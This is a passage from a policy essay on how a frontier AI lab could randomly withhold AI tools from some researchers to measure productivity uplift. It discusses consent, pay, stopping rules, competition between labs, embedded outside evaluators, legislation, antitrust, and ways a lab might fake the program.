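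Both sides would expect some opposition at a lab, because withholding AI tools would be unpopular even outside a trial. Dietvorst and colleagues advise organizations to avoid testing objectionable policies, and a lab would come closer to following that advice by withholding only the newest model. The lab can also point out that it introduced AI without a trial or anyone's consent. Meyer (2019) argues in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* that organizations with captive audiences, including businesses, often have an ethical obligation to test the effects of what they do.

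### Terms that staff could accept

The best time to ask for agreement is before someone joins, when they can still turn down the job. The lab should describe the program in its offers, and give existing staff several months' notice and a vote or consultation on the rules. All 600 staff need to know what the lab records, because those in the comparison group supply data too.

Compensation should be a fixed addition to pay for each withheld week, regardless of what researchers produce, so that it doesn't affect how hard they work. The 29% of salary from METR's survey could be a starting point. If many people still opt out, the lab can raise the payment and see whether they rejoin, which would also show how much they need to be paid to work without AI.

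Urgent safety work needs an exemption, but one too narrow for managers to apply to every deadline. It might include fixing a security hole, responding to an incident, or finishing a test that a release decision depends on. Someone outside the team should approve each request before the draw, and the lab should leave exempt people out of both groups. When an emergency arises during the week, a researcher whose tools are withheld should get them back at once but still count as withheld in the main analysis.

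A medical trial usually stops when one treatment is clearly better. That rule would end a withholding program after its first round with a clear result, so the lab needs rules based on harm. It could suspend the program if two serious incidents in a year involved staff whose tools were withheld at the time. If the lab has about 20 serious incidents a year and withholding has no effect on them, an average of about 0.23 a year would involve those staff, and the chance of two or more would be 2%. Suspending after one incident would stop a harmless program about one year in five.

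The program should also stop withholding all AI once no decision depends on the result. If the interval for u lies entirely above 3.5 and the lab has already adopted its strictest safeguards, another 30 people would give up their tools without affecting any decision. The lab could then withhold only the newest model, and resume full rounds if it proposed to relax those safeguards.

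## Whether competing labs could keep such a program running

Even if staff accept the terms, a lab's executives may decide that a withholding program would put them at too great a disadvantage against rivals without one. The lab alone bears the burden of each round, but anyone can use the results it publishes. Each lab would then prefer that another do the measuring, and if they all reason this way, none will run a program.

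### Two labs that would each rather stop

Suppose two labs can each run a program that costs the lab running it 2 units a year. Each program yields a published result worth 1.5 units to each lab, because AI's effect on one lab's researchers is good evidence of its effect on the other's.

| | Lab B runs its program | Lab B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A runs its program** | Each lab gains 1 | A loses 0.5 and B gains 1.5 |
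| **Lab A stops** | A gains 1.5 and B loses 0.5 | Neither gains anything |

If both labs run their programs, each gets two results together worth 3 units and gives up 2 units to run its own program, for a net gain of 1. But each lab does 0.5 better by stopping, whatever the other does, because it saves 2 units and loses only the 1.5 that its own result was worth. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs stop and each misses out on the gain of 1.

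The argument holds only if a lab's own result is worth less to it than what it gives up to run the program. If the result were worth 2.5 units to the lab that produced it, running the program would leave that lab 0.5 units better off whatever its rival did. In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to adopt extra safeguards, the lab lost 1.1 days of output getting a good estimate of u, and the estimate saved about 7.6. Those numbers were invented, but a lab facing a decision like that has a selfish reason to run the program.

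Secrecy stops a rival from benefiting from the result, but it doesn't make a program worthwhile if it costs 2 units and returns 1.5. It helps only when publishing would harm the lab. Suppose the result is worth 2.5 units to the lab, but publishing it helps the rival enough that the lab loses 0.75. A lab that has to publish gets only 1.75, less than the program's cost of 2, so it stops. A lab that can keep the result private gets 2.5 and continues. Such a program could run for years without the public learning anything from it.

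Because a standing program repeats, each lab can also respond to what the other does. Suppose each runs its program until it finds that the other has stopped, and then stops for good. If a lab values each year's gain at δ times the previous year's, continuing forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). A lab that secretly stops and escapes notice for k years gets 1.5 in each of those years and nothing afterward. Continuing is at least as good if

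1.5 · (1 − δᵏ) ≤ 1, or δᵏ ≥ 1/3

A δ of one third is enough if the other lab notices within a year, but δ has to be at least 0.76 if noticing takes four years. Labs may not value the future that much. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) points to statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. Executives who believe this may care little about measurements they could share in 2030.

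### Companies that withhold things from customers

Competition has not stopped online companies from running holdouts for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) studied one at Facebook, which has shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% or so of its users since 2013. Facebook loses the ad revenue from those users but can measure how advertising affects their use of the site. The example lab would withhold AI for 1.15% of its research time, which is larger than Facebook's share but of the same order of magnitude.

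eBay ran a riskier test in 2012, which Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) describe in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. The company stopped buying ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included the word "eBay", and nearly all of the lost clicks came back through the unpaid results. It then switched off its other Google search ads in about 30% of US market areas, a share it chose partly to limit the possible damage. Sales hardly changed, and Blake and colleagues estimated that the ads had returned −63% on the money spent. The result was valuable to eBay whether or not its competitors read about it.

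Facebook and eBay were deciding how to spend money, so the results were very valuable to the companies themselves. A lab's executives already believe that AI helps their researchers, and they would keep using it even if u were 1.5 instead of 2.5. They might care more about the number when dividing up chips, since agents working for staff compete for computing power with training runs and paying customers. Neither Facebook nor eBay had to persuade employees to work without their tools, and eBay's test was temporary. Still, these cases show that firms will give up revenue to answer a question that matters to their business, so competition alone is a weak reason to expect a program to fail.

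### What Anthropic gave up in November 2026

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, a frontier lab. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if necessary. It also moved more than 100 technical employees away from teams that advance its models' capabilities, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

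Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks very substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. Its median delay is only two to three days, because other research continues while pretraining waits (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the real delay would be slightly longer than the model's estimate. The example lab would lose about 2.1 days of research output a year to its program at u = 2. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest Anthropic has already accepted a setback of roughly that size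 without any rival doing the same.

Anthropic also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Lifland projects that keeping this rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

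Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate as protection against runaway progress. That criticism matters less for a withholding program, which can be useful without slowing a lab down. The program's burden only has to be small enough for a lab to accept, and Anthropic's decisions show that a lab will voluntarily accept some burden.

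Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though one morning's price doesn't show what investors thought of the delay itself. The announcement also brought the company credit for caution, but a monthly table of u estimates would attract much less attention.

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company, but his company has adopted less than a quarter of that. We would expect this from the two-lab example, since a lab may take a small step alone and still want the law to require a larger one from everybody.

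### Why the 14-day wait is not a trial

The waiting period does not measure what a new model adds to capabilities research, because everyone doing that research goes without the model at the same time, leaving no comparison group that has it. If output rises on the fifteenth day, the cause may be the new model or a training run that finished that week. Safety researchers could use the model earlier under Anthropic's rule, but comparing them with capabilities researchers would mix the effect of the model with differences between the two kinds of work.

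A lab could turn the wait into a trial by ending it at different times for different people. Suppose the example lab gives the new model to a random 300 of its researchers on day 14 and to the other 300 on day 21. If the model multiplies output by 1.2, the second group loses 300 × (1 − 1/1.2), or 50, researcher-weeks of AI-assisted work during the extra week. If weekly log output has a standard deviation of 0.6, the lab would have about a 96% chance of detecting the gain from that single release, compared with 37% in the usual monthly round, which withholds tools from only 30 people.

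This design would still measure only the new model's gain over the previous one, during a week when the first group was learning to use it. It is easier to ask of executives, however, because the lab is already holding the model back and would only be staggering its release.

### Release pressure, staff who could leave, and secrecy

Competitive pressure could discourage labs from keeping such a program running. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies stated that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development across the industry. Amodei (2026) also warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

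A lab under this pressure would probably postpone one round because a release was due, and then postpone the next, rather than cancel its program outright. Anthropic was releasing about one model a month in 2026, so skipping every month with a release would have cancelled nearly every round. Microsoft ended its GitHub Copilot trial early even though it had far less at stake.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticized earlier temporary slowdowns at AI companies, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A withholding schedule that executives can suspend whenever they are busy would be neither predictable nor verifiable, so the lab should write down in advance which emergencies justify skipping a round.

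Staff could also leave for a competitor that promises never to take their agents away. Labs compete for a small number of experienced researchers, and METR's second trial showed that some developers turn down money to avoid working without AI. But nobody knows whether a few weeks without AI would outweigh pay, colleagues and interesting work. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that many lab employees want better control over the speed of AI progress, although asking a government to help slow the industry is much easier than writing code without AI for a week.

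Amodei argues that recruitment can also spread good practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in it. This could help a withholding program only if the program attracted candidates more than it put them off.

The remaining obstacle is secrecy. A single ratio reveals less than training methods do, but rivals could still learn from it how useful the lab's unreleased models are. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and a published u of 1.3 could disappoint shareholders who had expected 3. A high figure might lead to stricter safeguards. Executives could therefore have reasons to hide almost any result, which makes a program with compulsory publication harder to sustain than a private one.

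### Evaluators inside the labs

An outside evaluator could keep the program going by holding the schedule, running the draw and reporting missed rounds. Six METR employees now working in Anthropic's offices could do this. The company has given them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

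These terms improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic then had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR therefore works with both companies and could confirm to each, without sharing results, that the other had run its rounds. That would reduce how long a lab could hide that it had stopped.

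Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company shares some material with evaluators but won't publish it. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. A withholding program fits this arrangement well, since the evaluator could examine individual records and publish only the estimate and its interval.

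In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties would probably disqualify an auditor.

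The objection about the evaluator's authority is the most serious one for a standing program. A lab that wants to end its rounds can also end the evaluator's access, and the public would then learn only that both had stopped. Amodei's proposed legislation would prevent labs from ending that access by requiring every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. Until such a law takes effect, an evaluator can embarrass a lab for ending its rounds but can't stop it from doing so.

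A shared protocol would also help. Labs could withhold tools from the same share of staff, use the same round length and exemption rules, and hold their rounds in the same week so that no lab gained an advantage. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An evaluator could repeat the same checks at every lab under a shared protocol. The labs' u values would still not be strictly comparable, because their researchers do different work, but an outsider could compare the trends.

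### What current laws and bills would require

No current US law requires an AI company to withhold AI from its staff or to measure uplift. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish frameworks for managing risk, including risk from models used only internally. IFP notes that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a lab chose to run a withholding program and relied on the result in such an assessment, the result might appear in the summary.

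The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A provider can meet these duties by testing its models, without comparing researchers who have AI with researchers who don't. Some lawyers also argue that a research exemption places testing inside companies outside the Act, The Next Web reported in October.

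IFP describes three pending US bills that come closer to the subject:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research.
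- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report dangerous activities or violations of the law.

None of these would require randomized withholding. The incident reporting bill could even discourage it, because a lab that measured a high u might create evidence it had to report. The lab could argue that u measures what people achieve when they direct AI, while the bill concerns what a model does unprompted. But its lawyers would probably prefer to avoid that argument, most simply by not measuring u.

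### Whether to make labs publish

IFP wants companies to publish far more about automated research, including how their use of staff and AI is changing, how often people review AI's work and how quickly their models are improving. It thinks secrecy concerns are manageable for most of this. The leading companies probably already know the industry-wide technical facts, and IFP thinks the public interest in each company's automation outweighs the commercial sensitivity.

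Even so, IFP advises against making these disclosures compulsory. It would legally require companies to publish only risk management information, including their safety frameworks and the documents that specify how their models should behave. It would also have companies report incidents to the government. This fits IFP's tests for any policy adopted now, which are that it should impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small, not disadvantage cautious companies, and not create a regulatory system that someone could misuse.

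A mandate to publish u could fail those tests. The law would have to define research output precisely enough to enforce, which would give companies a reason to organize work around the definition. If it required publication only from labs that ran a program, it would penalize them for running one. If it required every lab to run a program, regulators would be ordering companies to take tools away from their employees based on a method that nobody has tried at a frontier lab.

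If publication is voluntary, a lab can choose to publish only when the number suits it. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and outside groups track their metrics and that governments support the effort. Government support is compatible with IFP's objection to mandates. IFP itself wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside frontier companies.

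In the two-lab example, a government could keep both programs running by paying each lab slightly more than 0.5 units a year, a quarter of a program's cost. It could require the labs to publish every round in return, including those with inconvenient results. Payment seems a better start than a mandate because, if the method turns out not to work, a government can withdraw funding more easily than it can repeal a law.

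### How antitrust law affects a joint program

Labs that coordinate their rounds risk being accused of agreeing to compete less. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

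A measurement program that sets each lab back a few days a year is a much weaker basis for an antitrust claim than a general slowdown. Some ways of organizing it would still be legally dangerous. If labs sent each other their monthly results directly, they would be exchanging current information about their productivity. If they agreed on how much extra to pay staff for a week without AI, they would be fixing wages, and if they promised not to recruit each other's staff who were assigned to work without AI, they would be making a no-poach agreement. US prosecutors have brought criminal cases over both wage-fixing and no-poach agreements.

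It would be safer for an independent body to publish a protocol and for each lab to decide alone whether to adopt it and what to pay its staff. The evaluator could delay publishing results so that they revealed little about current plans. Regulators' guidance on this kind of measurement would probably be enough, and easier to obtain than an exemption covering the overall pace of AI development.

### Running the program in name only

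A lab that has promised to run a program but doesn't want the result can follow the schedule without learning much. It could remove its most important researchers from the list before the draw, or warn people on Friday so their agents can do next week's work over the weekend. It could suspend a researcher's chat assistant but leave her scheduled agents running. Managers might give staff who lose their tools planning work for the week, or encourage them to take a holiday. The lab could also choose a measure of output that AI hardly affects, such as the number of project updates people file.

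Outsiders can detect some of this from the published figures alone. At the example lab, chance alone gives each round's log u a standard error of about 0.11. If the true u stayed at 2 all year, about a third of the monthly estimates should fall outside the range from 1.8 to 2.2, and the probability that all twelve honestly reported figures would be within 5% of 2 is about 3 in a million. A lab could pass this check by making up realistic scatter, so someone also needs to see the records.

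An evaluator embedded in the lab can check the draw directly. Before each round, the lab would give the evaluator a complete staff list, which the evaluator could compare with the payroll. On Monday morning, the lab and the evaluator would each run the same program on that list, using a number nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a public lottery. If their lists of 30 names differed, it would mean someone had altered the draw.

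The evaluator could also look for signs of cheating in past rounds. If it identifies the 60 researchers who use AI most, an honest draw of 30 researchers from 600 would miss all 60 about 4% of the time, and two draws in a row would both miss them about once in 650 tries. The evaluator could also check whether withheld staff took more leave than their colleagues, and whether their agents really stopped. Unusually heavy AI use by their teammates would be another warning sign.

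Logs don't show all AI use, so the evaluator should privately interview some of the staff assigned to work without AI. If 10 of the 30 had kept using it, five random interviews would miss all 10 about 11% of the time, and ten interviews would miss them less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that people answer honestly, which an amnesty would encourage.

The lab could also collect good data but describe the result misleadingly. Anthropic's August Risk Report came close to this. Its public version put the speed-up below two without showing how close to two it was. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. As Brinsa recounts, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".
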